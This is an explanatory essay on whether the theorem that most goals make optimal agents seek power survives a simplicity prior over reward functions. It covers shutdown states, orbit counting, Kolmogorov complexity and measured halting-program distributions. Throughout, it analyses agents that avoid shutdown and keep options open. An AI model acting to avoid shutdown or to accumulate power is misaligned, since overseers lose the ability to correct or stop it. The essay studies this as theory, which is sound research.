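# Power-seeking when a few shortest reward programs carry most of the probability

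## What does "most goals seek power" claim, and what is a simplicity prior?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips both do better if they stay switched on, hold resources and keep their options open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in 2012. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, and so never developed a survival instinct. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treated the dispute mathematically, and its 2021 version contains the theorem behind the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking.

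That theorem counts each goal once. A simplicity prior assigns higher probability to goals that shorter computer programs can compute. The theorem comes from reinforcement learning, and the prior comes from the theory of computation.

### Environments, goals and power

The environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and a rule, possibly random, for which state follows each action. A reward function R gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Agents may care less about later rewards than earlier ones, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy collects more discounted reward. An agent that cares about the distant future as much as the near future instead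 maximises average reward, the long-run mean per step.

An example environment has five states. The agent starts in a hall. If it halts, it enters a shutdown state S and stays there for good. If it goes on, it reaches a corridor, and from there it can enter room A or room B, where it also stays for good. An agent that maximises average reward ignores the rewards in the hall and the corridor because it passes through them only briefly. It compares the rewards R(S), R(A) and R(B) and heads for the largest. Halting is strictly better when R(S) exceeds both other numbers. Going on is strictly better when R(A) or R(B) exceeds R(S). Otherwise, the agent is indifferent. A strict goal is a reward function that makes one of the compared actions strictly better.

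Going on is the power-seeking action in this example: it keeps more future outcomes reachable than its alternative does. Turner and colleagues also gave power a number. They define the POWER of a state s as the value that an optimal agent can expect from s onward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the best of n final states has an expected reward of n/(n + 1). With γ close to 1, the shutdown state therefore has a POWER of 1/2, the corridor about 2/3 and the hall about 3/4.

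The claim that optimal agents seek power in this sense is not a tautology. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. For most goals in that environment, gaining the extra power is a detour. Whether seeking power is optimal depends on the structure of the environment, so the theorem needs conditions.

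### The orbit theorem

In the first versions of the paper, "most" depended on the assumption that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. In the five-state example, S is then one of three states equally likely to have the highest reward, so going on is optimal with probability 2/3. The assumption is convenient, but few goals that anyone would write down treat states as unrelated. Turner and colleagues replaced it with orbits in 2021.

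The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions you can get by permuting its values among the states. For example, the function that gives 1 to S and 0 to the other four states has an orbit of five members, one for each state that can get the 1. Halting is better if the 1 is on S, and going on is better if it is on A or B. If it is on the hall or the corridor, an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent. A reward function with five different values has an orbit of 120 members, of which 40 make halting better and 80 make going on better.

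The theorem compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state. Each action makes a set of outcomes possible, where an outcome is a record of how much (discounted) time a policy spends in each state. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Suppose that the outcomes of a contain a copy of the outcomes of a′, and that the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking one of the two. Then every orbit has at least as many reward functions for which a is optimal and a′ is not as reward functions for which a′ is optimal and a is not. If ties count in favour of a, it does at least as well as a′ in at least half of every orbit. This is a counting claim, meaning a claim about the share of reward functions that have some property when each counts equally.

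The proof relies on a single swap, which the five-state example shows in full. If a goal makes halting strictly better, S has a higher reward than A and B. Swapping the rewards of S and A puts the highest of the three in room A, so the agent should go on. Two different halting goals never become the same goal under this swap, because repeating it restores each original. Every halting goal in the orbit therefore has its own partner that favours going on, so halting goals cannot be in the majority. Swapping S with B also works, and the partners it produces all differ from those of the first swap. Going on is therefore better under at least two thirds of the strict goals in any orbit that contains some. Turner and colleagues left open in this paper whether, for environments in general, a million such swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

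The same result applies to probability distributions over reward functions, or priors. Permuting the states turns one prior into another, so priors have orbits too. If a prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, and its orbit has only one member. Since the result holds for at least half of every orbit, it must hold for that prior, which gives the older result as a special case.

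Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies at every discount rate are hard to find. Their result for average reward is easier to apply because it only requires long-run patterns to match, meaning the states or cycles in which agents end up. It implies that, for any one state in which an agent can remain for ever, agents that maximise average reward tend (in the orbit sense) to end up somewhere else if another such state is reachable. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. In Pac-Man, for instance, the "game over" screen is one final state, and a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions over the game's states, it is optimal not to die immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the usual score.

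The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, and Turner and colleagues write that it does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which aims for a more general treatment, notes that this theorem and several related ones make substantial assumptions about the agent's decision situation.

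Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". Thorstad's example is an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Many permutations of these values would make it better to stay on, but the agent maximises its own values, not the permuted ones. The orbit is evidence about behaviour only if we also assume that the agent could about as easily have ended up with one of the permuted goals.

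Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the way a model divides the world into states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its outcomes contain copies of all those available elsewhere, and by the same theorem most goals favour entering it. One reply is that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument, which depends on letting the values of similar states vary freely.

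The answer already involves preferring some goals to others. A rule that gives all the Dreamland states one value is shorter to write down than a rule that gives each its own. Turner and colleagues note that "most" in their theorem weights each member of an orbit equally, while in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Kolmogorov complexity provides a precise rule for assigning unequal weights, based on description length.

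### Weighting goals by the length of their programs

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that makes a fixed computer, called the reference machine, print something and stop. The machine must be universal, meaning it can simulate any other computer, and prefix-free, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. If 0 is a valid program, for example, no other program can start with 0, so the valid programs could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. Being prefix-free lets the machine recognise where a program ends without an end marker.

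Prefix-freeness also turns lengths into probabilities. If the machine reads its input bits from fair coin tosses, a given program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L). Two different programs can never both come up, so the probabilities of all programs sum to at most one. For the four strings above, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. In general the sum falls short of one because some sequences of tosses never lead to an output.

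The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. The universal prior gives x the probability that the coin-fed machine prints x. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* gives the formula:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x

where |p| is the length of p. "Simplicity prior" is the looser name for any weighting that favours short descriptions, and the universal prior is its standard exact form. The few shortest programs make up the head of the prior, and all the longer ones together make up its tail. On some reference machines the head carries most of the weight.

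An object may have many programs, and in principle a crowd of long ones could give it a large weight without any short one. Leonid Levin's coding theorem rules this out:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x))

The constant C depends on the reference machine but not on x. The left half follows immediately because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves the right half by building a second machine. That machine computes better and better lower estimates of m(x) for every x and reserves for each object a slice of the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to its estimate. The binary address of a slice then serves as a program for the object, and its length is at most 4 bits more than −log₂ m(x). The reference machine can simulate the second one by adding a fixed number of bits to each program, so the object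 has a short program on the reference machine too. An object's total weight is therefore 2 to the power minus K, up to a constant factor.

All of this depends on a choice of computer. The invariance theorem limits the dependence: for any two universal prefix-free machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the reason using Java and LISP. One can write a Java-to-LISP compiler in LISP. Adding this compiler to the front of a Java program gives a LISP program for the same object, and the added length is the length of the compiler, whatever the object is. In the prior, adding a constant to a program's length multiplies its weight by a constant factor.

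The constant need not be small. If the translation takes 100 bits, the weight of an object can change by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. It is also easy to build a machine that favours one chosen object. The single bit 0 becomes the program for that object, and every other program is a 1 followed by a program of the old machine. The new machine is still universal and prefix-free, and no object's complexity has risen by more than one bit, but the chosen object now has at least half of the total weight. Such constants soon stop mattering for long sequences of data, but they may matter a great deal for short objects, and a goal can be a short object.

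The universal prior owes its name to dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ there is a positive constant c_μ such that, for every x,

m(x) ≥ c_μ · μ(x)

For every computable distribution μ, the universal prior gives each outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Grünwald and Vitányi give this fraction as roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so the fraction is relatively large for simple distributions and tiny for complicated ones. Neither the universal prior nor K is computable. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x), but no general procedure can certify that no shorter program exists.

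This scheme also applies to reward functions. With finitely many states and rational values, a reward function is a finite table, which a program can print. An environment with 1,000 states and rewards of only 0 or 1 has 2^1000 possible reward functions. At most one in 2^100 of these has a program of 900 bits or fewer, so functions with short programs barely affect a count that treats all functions equally. The universal prior gives more weight to functions with short programs. A function with a 30-bit program has a weight of at least 2^(−30), while a function with no program under 1,000 bits has at most C · 2^(−1000).

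Under such a prior the number of power-seeking goals no longer fixes their probability. Among the strict goals for a given pair of actions, their share is

(total weight of the strict goals that favour the power-seeking action) / (total weight of all strict goals)

Under the universal prior, the swap in the orbit theorem still pairs every goal that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on. But the two goals may not be equally probable, because exchanging two rewards can change the length of the program that computes them. If an agent's goal is drawn from this prior, do power-seeking goals still have at least half the probability, and what determines whether they do?

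## How much of the universal prior sits on the shortest programs?

If a few short programs carry nearly all the weight of the universal prior, reading them would be enough to find out whether power-seeking goals have at least half the probability. If the weight is spread across millions of programs, answering that question would require a general argument.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but it can also double the number of possible programs. If the number of valid programs doubled with every bit, every length would have the same total weight. That can't continue forever, because all the weights together sum to at most one, so the number must grow more slowly than that. If it grows much more slowly, the shortest programs have almost all the weight, but if it nearly doubles with each bit, the weight spreads over a very wide range of lengths.

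### A register machine with exact counts

In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (2002), Calude, Dinneen and Shu counted the short halting programs for one machine. They wanted to calculate a Chaitin Omega number, the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses ever halts. This probability equals the total weight of all halting programs (their halting mass), so they had to find those programs. Their machine keeps whole numbers in registers and has eleven instructions, such as copying a register, comparing two registers or reading a bit of data. Each character of a program takes 7 bits. They ran every candidate of up to 84 bits, or 12 characters, for 100 instructions and proved that the ones still running would never stop.

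Multiplying the number of programs of length L by the weight 2^(−L) gives the mass at each length:

| Length in bits | Halting programs | Total weight | Share of the halting mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7.8 × 10^(−3) | 99.2% |
| 14 | 1 | 6.1 × 10^(−5) | 0.78% |
| 21 | 3 | 1.4 × 10^(−6) | 0.018% |
| 28 | 8 | 3.0 × 10^(−8) | 0.0004% |
| 35 | 50 | 1.5 × 10^(−9) | 0.00002% |
| 42 | 311 | 7.1 × 10^(−11) | less than 0.000001% |
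| 84 | 2,559,837 | 1.3 × 10^(−19) | about 2 × 10^(−15)% |

The total is about 0.007875. The single 7-bit program makes up 99.2% of it, and the two shortest programs together make up 99.98%. The other 3,199,831 halting programs of up to 84 bits make up almost all of the remaining 0.02%. Calude and colleagues proved that all longer programs add less than 2^(−68), or about 3 × 10^(−21), to the total.

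The 7-bit program contains only the halt instruction. The 14-bit program can only be the instruction that prints all registers, followed by halt, and it prints nothing because it has no registers. Neither program outputs anything that could serve as a goal, so a prior over reward functions has to discard such programs and rescale the weights of the rest.

On this machine, the mass stays concentrated on the shortest remaining length after rescaling. Without the 7-bit program, the 14-bit program has 97.7% of the remaining mass. Without either of them, the three 21-bit programs have 97.9%. For every cut in these counts, the shortest remaining length has at least 95% of the remaining mass. But the number of programs at that length keeps growing, and programs of equal length have equal weight, so the mass may be spread over many programs. If the shortest usable reward programs had 42 bits, as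 many as 311 of them could share the highest weight.

The encoding explains much of this. Seven bits can distinguish 128 characters, but programs use only 49, so all the programs of k characters together weigh at most (49/128)^k. The grammar also rules out most combinations of those 49. From 77 to 84 bits, the number of halting programs grows about fivefold while the weight of each one falls by a factor of 128, so their total mass drops by a factor of about 26.

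A universal machine cannot have a tail that shrinks geometrically like this, because it must be able to run any other machine's programs using only a fixed number of extra bits. The 2002 machine uses a whole 7-bit character for each bit of data, so giving a 1,000-bit program to a simulator takes 7,000 bits, plus the simulator itself. A better encoding can't close the gap, since a choice among 49 symbols conveys at most 5.6 bits but takes 7 bits to write.

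Chaitin had found a fault of this kind in a preliminary version, where the extra program length needed for simulation also had no fixed limit. Calude and colleagues believed they had fixed it. John Tromp disagreed in a 2009 comment under Sloane's *Binary expansion of a Chaitin Omega number Omega_U* (2003), an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. He pointed out that each data bit adds seven bits to the program. His objection is sound, so neither the invariance theorem nor dominance applies to the machine in the table.

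### The recomputation on a universal machine

In *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers* (2007), Calude and Dinneen repeated the calculation on a simpler machine. It has five instructions and an alphabet of 16 four-bit characters, so every 4-bit pattern is a character. In one variant, each bit of data adds only one bit to the program. Calude and Dinneen note that standard techniques prove this machine universal.

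Calude and Dinneen determined the first 40 bits of the machine's Omega number, which is about 0.062754. The 4-bit program that only halts contributes 0.0625, or 99.6% of the total. The next two programs are 13 bits each, and they read one bit of data and halt. These three programs have 99.98% of the mass, almost exactly the same share as the two shortest programs on the 2002 machine. By their bounds, all programs longer than 40 bits together have about 5.5 billionths of the total.

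Fixing the flaw makes the weights fall off more gently but does not remove the concentration. Without the three shortest programs, eight 20-bit programs have 76% of the remaining weight and eight 22-bit programs have 19%. These programs do hardly more than the three shortest. They put a value in a register or read two bits of data, and then they stop.

### Small Turing machines

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table, with one entry for each combination of internal state and symbol. With 5 states and 2 symbols, the table has ten entries, and each can be any of 22 instructions, so there are 22^10 possible machines, about 26.6 trillion. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) covered all of them in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, using symmetries to save work. They started each machine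 on a blank tape, ran it for up to 500 steps and recorded the string it left on the tape.

The machines that halted produced 99,608 different strings. The strings "0" and "1" each make up 17.5% of the outputs, the four two-bit strings 10.0% each, and the eight three-bit strings between 2.2% and 2.4% each. Those fourteen strings account for 93.2% of all outputs, and the twenty most common strings account for 95.4%.

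Soler-Toscano and colleagues computed these shares by dividing the number of machines that produce a string by the number that halt. This counts every machine equally, and because all the machines' tables are the same size, none gets extra weight for being short. The shares are therefore not values of the universal prior.

The concentration comes from many machines producing the same output. Of the 22 possible instructions for the first step, two write a symbol and halt. A machine with either instruction outputs just that symbol, whatever its other nine entries contain, so each instruction gives 22^9 machines with the same output.

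The share held by "0" and "1" also depends on the size of the machines. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, used the same method on smaller machines. The two strings' joint share falls from 100% with one state (50% each) to 66% with two (32.8% each) and 35% with five. None of these percentages shows how concentrated simplicity priors are in general.

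The order of the strings is more stable than their shares. Machines with 4 states produce 1,832 strings, and the ranking of these strings by frequency has a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking for 5 states. Soler-Toscano and colleagues estimate complexities from both sets of frequencies and find that they differ by at most about 5 bits. They take this as evidence that such estimates depend less on the choice of formalism than the invariance theorem alone would suggest. But both sets come from the same kind of machine, and a difference of 5 bits in complexity changes a string's weight by a factor of 32. The same goals could therefore be simple under two formalisms, while the simplest ten have 20% of the probability under one and 90% under the other.

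### How slowly the tail shrinks

On a universal machine there is a law for how the weight spreads over program lengths. Let a(n) be the total weight of all halting programs that are exactly n bits long. Then, for all n beyond some point,

a(n) ≈ 2^(−K(n))

where K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself, and ≈ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other.

We can show that a(n) cannot be much larger than this by building a machine that runs its input as the reference machine would and, if the run halts, prints the input's length. Given coin tosses as input, this machine prints n with probability a(n). The reference machine can simulate it by adding a fixed number of bits to the input, so the universal prior of n is at least a fixed fraction of a(n). By the coding theorem, that prior is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor.

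A machine that pads its programs shows that a(n) cannot be much smaller. It reads a program for some number n, then reads and ignores further bits until it has read n bits in total, and halts. The shortest program for n has K(n) bits, which leaves n − K(n) bits free. So 2^(n − K(n)) inputs of length n begin with that program, and their total weight is 2^(−K(n)). The reference machine has a version of each input that is longer by a fixed number of bits, and shifting n by a fixed amount changes K(n) by at most a constant.

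The total mass on programs of a given length therefore depends on how easy that length is to describe. Most numbers near 2^1000 take about 1,000 bits to describe, but 2^1000 itself has a far shorter description, so programs of exactly that length have much more total mass than programs of most nearby lengths.

The law also makes the tail extremely heavy. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (Bauwens, 2013) explains that the tail of any computable series with a finite sum is at most a constant factor larger than the tail of the universal prior. For example, the series with terms 1/(n · (log₂ n)²) has a finite sum, and its terms beyond N add up to about 0.69/log₂ N. That is 0.035 for N equal to a million and 0.017 for N equal to a trillion, so squaring N only halves the tail. The mass of all programs longer than N bits is at least a fixed multiple of this.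 On the 2002 machine, by contrast, one extra character cuts the mass by a factor of about 26.

*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) studies the function BP′(m), the smallest N such that all numbers above N together have less than 2^(−m) of the weight under the universal prior. This function grows faster than any computable function. Because a(n) follows the prior on numbers, one has to include programs of up to BP′(m) bits to leave less than 2^(−m) of the weight uncounted, up to a constant shift in m.

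Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, prove a related result about running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it halts. Getting within 2^(−m) of Omega this way takes at least BP′(m − c) terms, where c is a constant.

A simpler argument shows why the wait is so long. Once the sum is within less than 2^(−m) of Omega, every program of m bits or fewer that ever halts must already have halted, because the weight of one more would push the sum above Omega. The longest of their running times is a version of the busy-beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. No computable function is an upper bound on it for every m, because we would then know how long to wait before declaring that a program never halts, and no general procedure can decide that. For Turing machines with 2 symbols, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps with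 4 states and at least 47,176,870 steps with 5.

The 2007 machine is universal, so its tail obeys this law, but the programs beyond its three shortest have only 0.02% of the mass. This is possible because the law doesn't fix the constant factors. The machine can run the padded programs from the proof only if a simulator is placed in front of them, and a simulator of c bits multiplies their weight by 2^(−c). Code in this language is long. Calude and Dinneen's sample program for multiplying two numbers takes about 190 characters, or 760 bits, before any data. If the simulator took 500 bits, the part of the tail that the proof guarantees would start about 150 orders of magnitude below the head. It would shrink more slowly than any computable rate, but it would start too low to affect the total noticeably. In a terser language with a 10-bit simulator, the same tail could make a noticeable difference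 to the total.

A long program can also describe a simple goal. The padded programs ignore most of their bits, and they could all print the same simple reward function. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the five-state environment with the hall and the corridor has 32 reward functions. Every halting program in the tail prints either one of those 32 or something that is not a reward function, so the slow tail adds weight to the 32 goals but adds no new ones.

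When rewards can be any rational number, the tail contains new goals. For example, for every positive whole number n, there is a function that gives room A the reward n and every other state 0. Going on is better than halting under all of these functions, so the goals in a tail that holds much of the probability can still all favor the same action.

### Intelligence measures and the choice of machine

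Researchers who tried to define intelligence mathematically met the same problem with environments in place of goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a general measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. It scores an agent π by how well it does across all computable environments:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights come from a simplicity prior, so an agent's score may depend mostly on a few very simple environments.

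*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that a universal machine can put almost all of the weight on one chosen environment μ. The machine gives μ a one-bit program, which secures it at least half of the weight. Every other program that halts has to start with n + 1 zeros, so the other environments get very little. With n = 10, they weigh at most 1/2048 together, which leaves μ with at least 99.9% of the total. An agent's measured intelligence then depends almost entirely on how it does in μ.

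Hibbard's remedy was to set a minimum size for environments so that a few tiny ones could not dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, also shifted weight away from the simplest environments. Their definition gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's does, and their test adapts the environments to the agent's level. Both changes make sense for a measure, because its designers can choose what it rewards. But a prior over goals is supposed to express how likely an agent is to have each goal, so anyone who removes the shortest programs from it needs a reason to think that agents don't get their goals from such programs.

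The choice of machine can also remove the concentration. Hibbard mentions a universal machine that gives equal weight to a large set of programs and almost none to the rest. One could build such a machine for reward functions by having a 1 followed by 20 more bits print the function that assigns those bits to 20 states, and requiring every other program to start with a long run of zeros. The 1,048,576 functions with rewards of 0 or 1 then share almost all the weight equally, so more than a million of them are needed to make up 99% of it. On this machine, the universal prior nearly reproduces the equal count behind the orbit theorem.

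On every machine, the prior is concentrated in the sense that finitely many programs carry all but an arbitrarily small part of it. Hibbard makes a similar point about environments, finitely many of which determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. But this is true of any probability distribution over a list of objects, and for this prior no computable formula gives the maximum program length one must include. Whether a handful of programs carry most of the weight, which is a stronger sense of concentration, depends on the machine. They do on both register machines, though the top programs there print no goals, and they don't on the machine with a million equally probable top programs. Dominance still guarantees an evenly spread component on every universal machine, but the size of that component is a constant that also depends on the machine.

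The priors of two similar machines can differ only by a limited factor. Suppose that the head outweighs everything else by 6,000 to 1 on one machine, and that translating a program in either direction adds at most 5 bits. On the other machine, the weight of the same objects falls by at most a factor of 32 and the weight of the rest rises by at most a factor of 32, so the odds are still at least about 6 to 1. If translation adds 7 bits, the head is no longer guaranteed to outweigh the rest, and translation between ordinary programming languages can add hundreds. Anyone whose argument relies on the head of the prior therefore has to specify a language and count the programs in it, even if the language has only six tokens.

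## Why does counting goals stop settling the question?

Suppose we have chosen a programming language and found the length of the shortest program for every goal. An example with three goals is small enough to show in full how these lengths affect the count.

### Three goals with programs of different lengths

In an example from Alexander Turner's essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps whichever it takes for good. The example has the same structure as the environment with the hall and the corridor. Candy corresponds to shutdown, and waiting is the power-seeking action.

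Suppose each of three goals gives a reward of 1 to one outcome and 0 to everything else. The agent maximises average reward, so it loses nothing by waiting a step. If the three goals count equally, waiting is optimal with probability 2/3.

Now take a language in which the programs for the three goals are 0, 10 and 110. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 7/8. The missing 1/8 belongs to inputs that start with 111 and produce no goal. Dividing by 7/8 gives the goals probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The probability of waiting then depends on which program belongs to the candy goal:

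| Length of the candy program | Probability of the candy goal | Probability that waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4/7 | 3/7 (43%) |
| 2 bits | 2/7 | 5/7 (71%) |
| 3 bits | 1/7 | 6/7 (86%) |

In every row, two of the three goals favour waiting, but the agent will probably take the candy if the candy goal has the 1-bit program.

POWER, the formal measure of power, is an average over goals, so it changes with the prior. Turner and colleagues note that even a shutdown state has the highest possible POWER under a prior that is certain to reward it. In the candy example, the agent's first move takes it either to the candy or to the place where it waits. The POWER of each is the expected reward of the best outcome still reachable from there. With equal weights on the goals, that is 1/3 for the candy and 2/3 for the waiting place. If the candy goal has the 1-bit program, the candy's POWER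 rises to 4/7 and the waiting place's falls to 3/7, so by this measure the agent gains power by giving up its other options.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similar conclusion in a more abstract setting. We cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals, so the claim that power is a convergent goal may predict little. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power.

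### One prior and its permuted versions

The table is consistent with the orbit theorem, which concerns all permuted versions of a prior together. There are six ways to assign the three programs to the three goals, so this prior has six versions. The candy goal has each of the 1-bit, 2-bit and 3-bit programs in two versions. Waiting is more probable than taking the candy in four of the six, and the theorem requires only that it be more probable at least as often as it is less probable.

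The average over the six versions is (3/7 + 5/7 + 6/7)/3 = 2/3, the same as when the goals are counted equally. Any other weights would give the same average, because each goal holds each weight equally often across the permutations. With weights of 98%, 1% and 1%, for example, the average is still 2/3, but waiting has a probability of 2% in some versions and 99% in the others.

Averaging the six versions equally gives the prior that treats all three goals alike. Someone who knows the three program lengths, but not which goal has which, would therefore be right to give waiting a probability of 2/3. Once they look up the programs, that probability becomes 3/7, 5/7 or 6/7.

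Turner and colleagues point out that their results don't depend on uncertainty and hold even in the extreme case, where the prior puts all its probability on one reward function. If we know that an agent wants candy, it takes the candy, even though waiting is optimal under two of the three permuted priors.

In 2021 Turner explained the orbit theorem with an analogy to Minesweeper, a computer game in which the player clicks on tiles and loses by hitting a mine. His earlier results were like learning that at least half of the tiles hide mines. A player who clicks at random then hits a mine at least half the time, but a player who clicks on the left is safe if all the mines are on the right. The orbit theorem is like learning that, of any tile and its mirror image across the board's diagonal, at least one hides a mine. The mines then can't all be on the right, because some tiles on the left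 have mirror images that are also on the left. It also follows that, for any way of choosing tiles, either it or its mirror image hits a mine at least half the time. Turner listed the universal prior as one possible way of choosing.

But a player uses only one method of choosing, so if that method picks the safe tile from each pair, the danger in the mirrored method never matters. In the candy example, suppose that candy has the 1-bit program and chocolate the 2-bit program. Swapping the programs raises the probability of waiting from 3/7 to 5/7. The theorem's pairing guarantees that two such probabilities add up to at least 1, but only one of them applies to the actual agent.

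Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, raised this caveat in a summary of the result. In his example, an agent can go to a local store that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, tools and cleaning supplies. Swapping books with food turns a goal that favours the store into one that favours the supermarket. But if we know that the agent likes books and cares little about food, the swapped goal is very improbable, and its existence is hardly evidence about where the agent will go. Shah did not think a simplicity prior would automatically favour the store, because a program can carry out the swap itself. The length of that program limits how improbable the swapped goal can be.

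Turner and colleagues also write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. But they concede that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Designers may still find it hard to specify one without bad incentives.

Some variants may have no program at all. Turner's essay notes that designers often compute rewards from a few features of each state, and that a permuted goal need not be expressible in those features. For example, if sugar content is the only feature, a goal can reward either more sugar or less. Candy has the most sugar, chocolate has some and a hug has none. Rewarding more sugar favours candy and rewarding less favours the hug, so neither goal makes chocolate the best outcome. Waiting is then optimal for half of the available goals instead of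 two thirds.

### More outcomes behind waiting

One might expect a richer environment to overwhelm any such bias. With a million outcomes behind waiting, the candy goal has a million rivals.

This is correct when goals are counted equally. Turner and colleagues had left open whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency, and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* shows that they do. If waiting leads to n times as many outcomes as taking the candy, waiting is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted versions of any goal. The reasoning is the same as for the two thirds in the five-state example, with n swaps instead of two.

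The numbers don't have to divide evenly. If dying leads to 2 final states and surviving leads to 51, then 25 separate copies of the 2 states fit into the 51, which guarantees survival a share of at least 25/26. Turner conjectured that the share is at least 51/53.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a general proof for any decision-maker whose choices depend on permutable parameters. The proof requires several permutations that each turn a leaning towards the smaller set of outcomes into a leaning towards the larger one, and the sets of parameters these permutations produce must not overlap.

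Turner concludes that in a world with trillions of things to do while alive, nearly all variants of a goal make survival optimal. That is a share of variants that count equally, and program weights can give a very different share. Extend the language of the candy example so that there is one goal for each outcome and one program of each length: 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. The probability that waiting is optimal is then:

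| Outcomes behind waiting | All goals equal | Candy program has 1 bit | Candy program has 2 bits | Candy program has 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 49.2% | 74.6% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

If the candy program is 1 bit long and waiting can lead to n outcomes, the probability of waiting is exactly (2^n − 1)/(2^(n+1) − 1), which approaches one half as n grows but never reaches it.

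When all goals count equally, each new outcome lowers the probability of every goal already on the list, so the candy goal's share falls from 1/3 to 1/1,001. But a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L) regardless of how many other programs there are. Since all the weights sum to at most 1, a goal with such a program has at least 2^(−L) of the probability, and the goals that favour waiting have at most 1 − 2^(−L), even as new goals are added. In this language, all the programs longer than 10 bits together weigh less than a thousandth, however many there are.

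On a universal machine the tail shrinks more slowly than this, but the ceiling does not depend on the speed. Suppose the kth goal has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and candy comes first. The probability of waiting is 45.5% if it leads to 10 outcomes and 49.95% if it leads to 1,000. Extra outcomes keep raising the probability noticeably for longer, but they still can't raise it above one half.

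The ceiling depends on the candy program staying short as the environment grows. If the language numbers 1,024 outcomes and uses 10 bits for each, the candy program is the same length as every other program, and the result is the same as when all goals are counted equally. Candy keeps its advantage only if the language can specify it in fewer bits than the other outcomes.

Thorstad argues for a similar limit without using program lengths. In his example, a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. One of the two permutations of these values favours robbery. If the person could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime. Thorstad thinks the longer list of crimes hardly raises the chance that the person would have turned out to be a criminal, because of how people and artificial agents learn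 their values. A simplicity prior leads to the same conclusion only if the decent goal has a short program, which the prior does not guarantee.

As with Dreamland, the equal count also depends on how finely a model divides each side. If the modeller distinguishes red candy from green, each side has two final outcomes, and the share of single-outcome goals that favour waiting drops from 2/3 to 1/2. A reader of Turner's essay objected that the argument assumes a similar level of detail everywhere, and Turner agreed.

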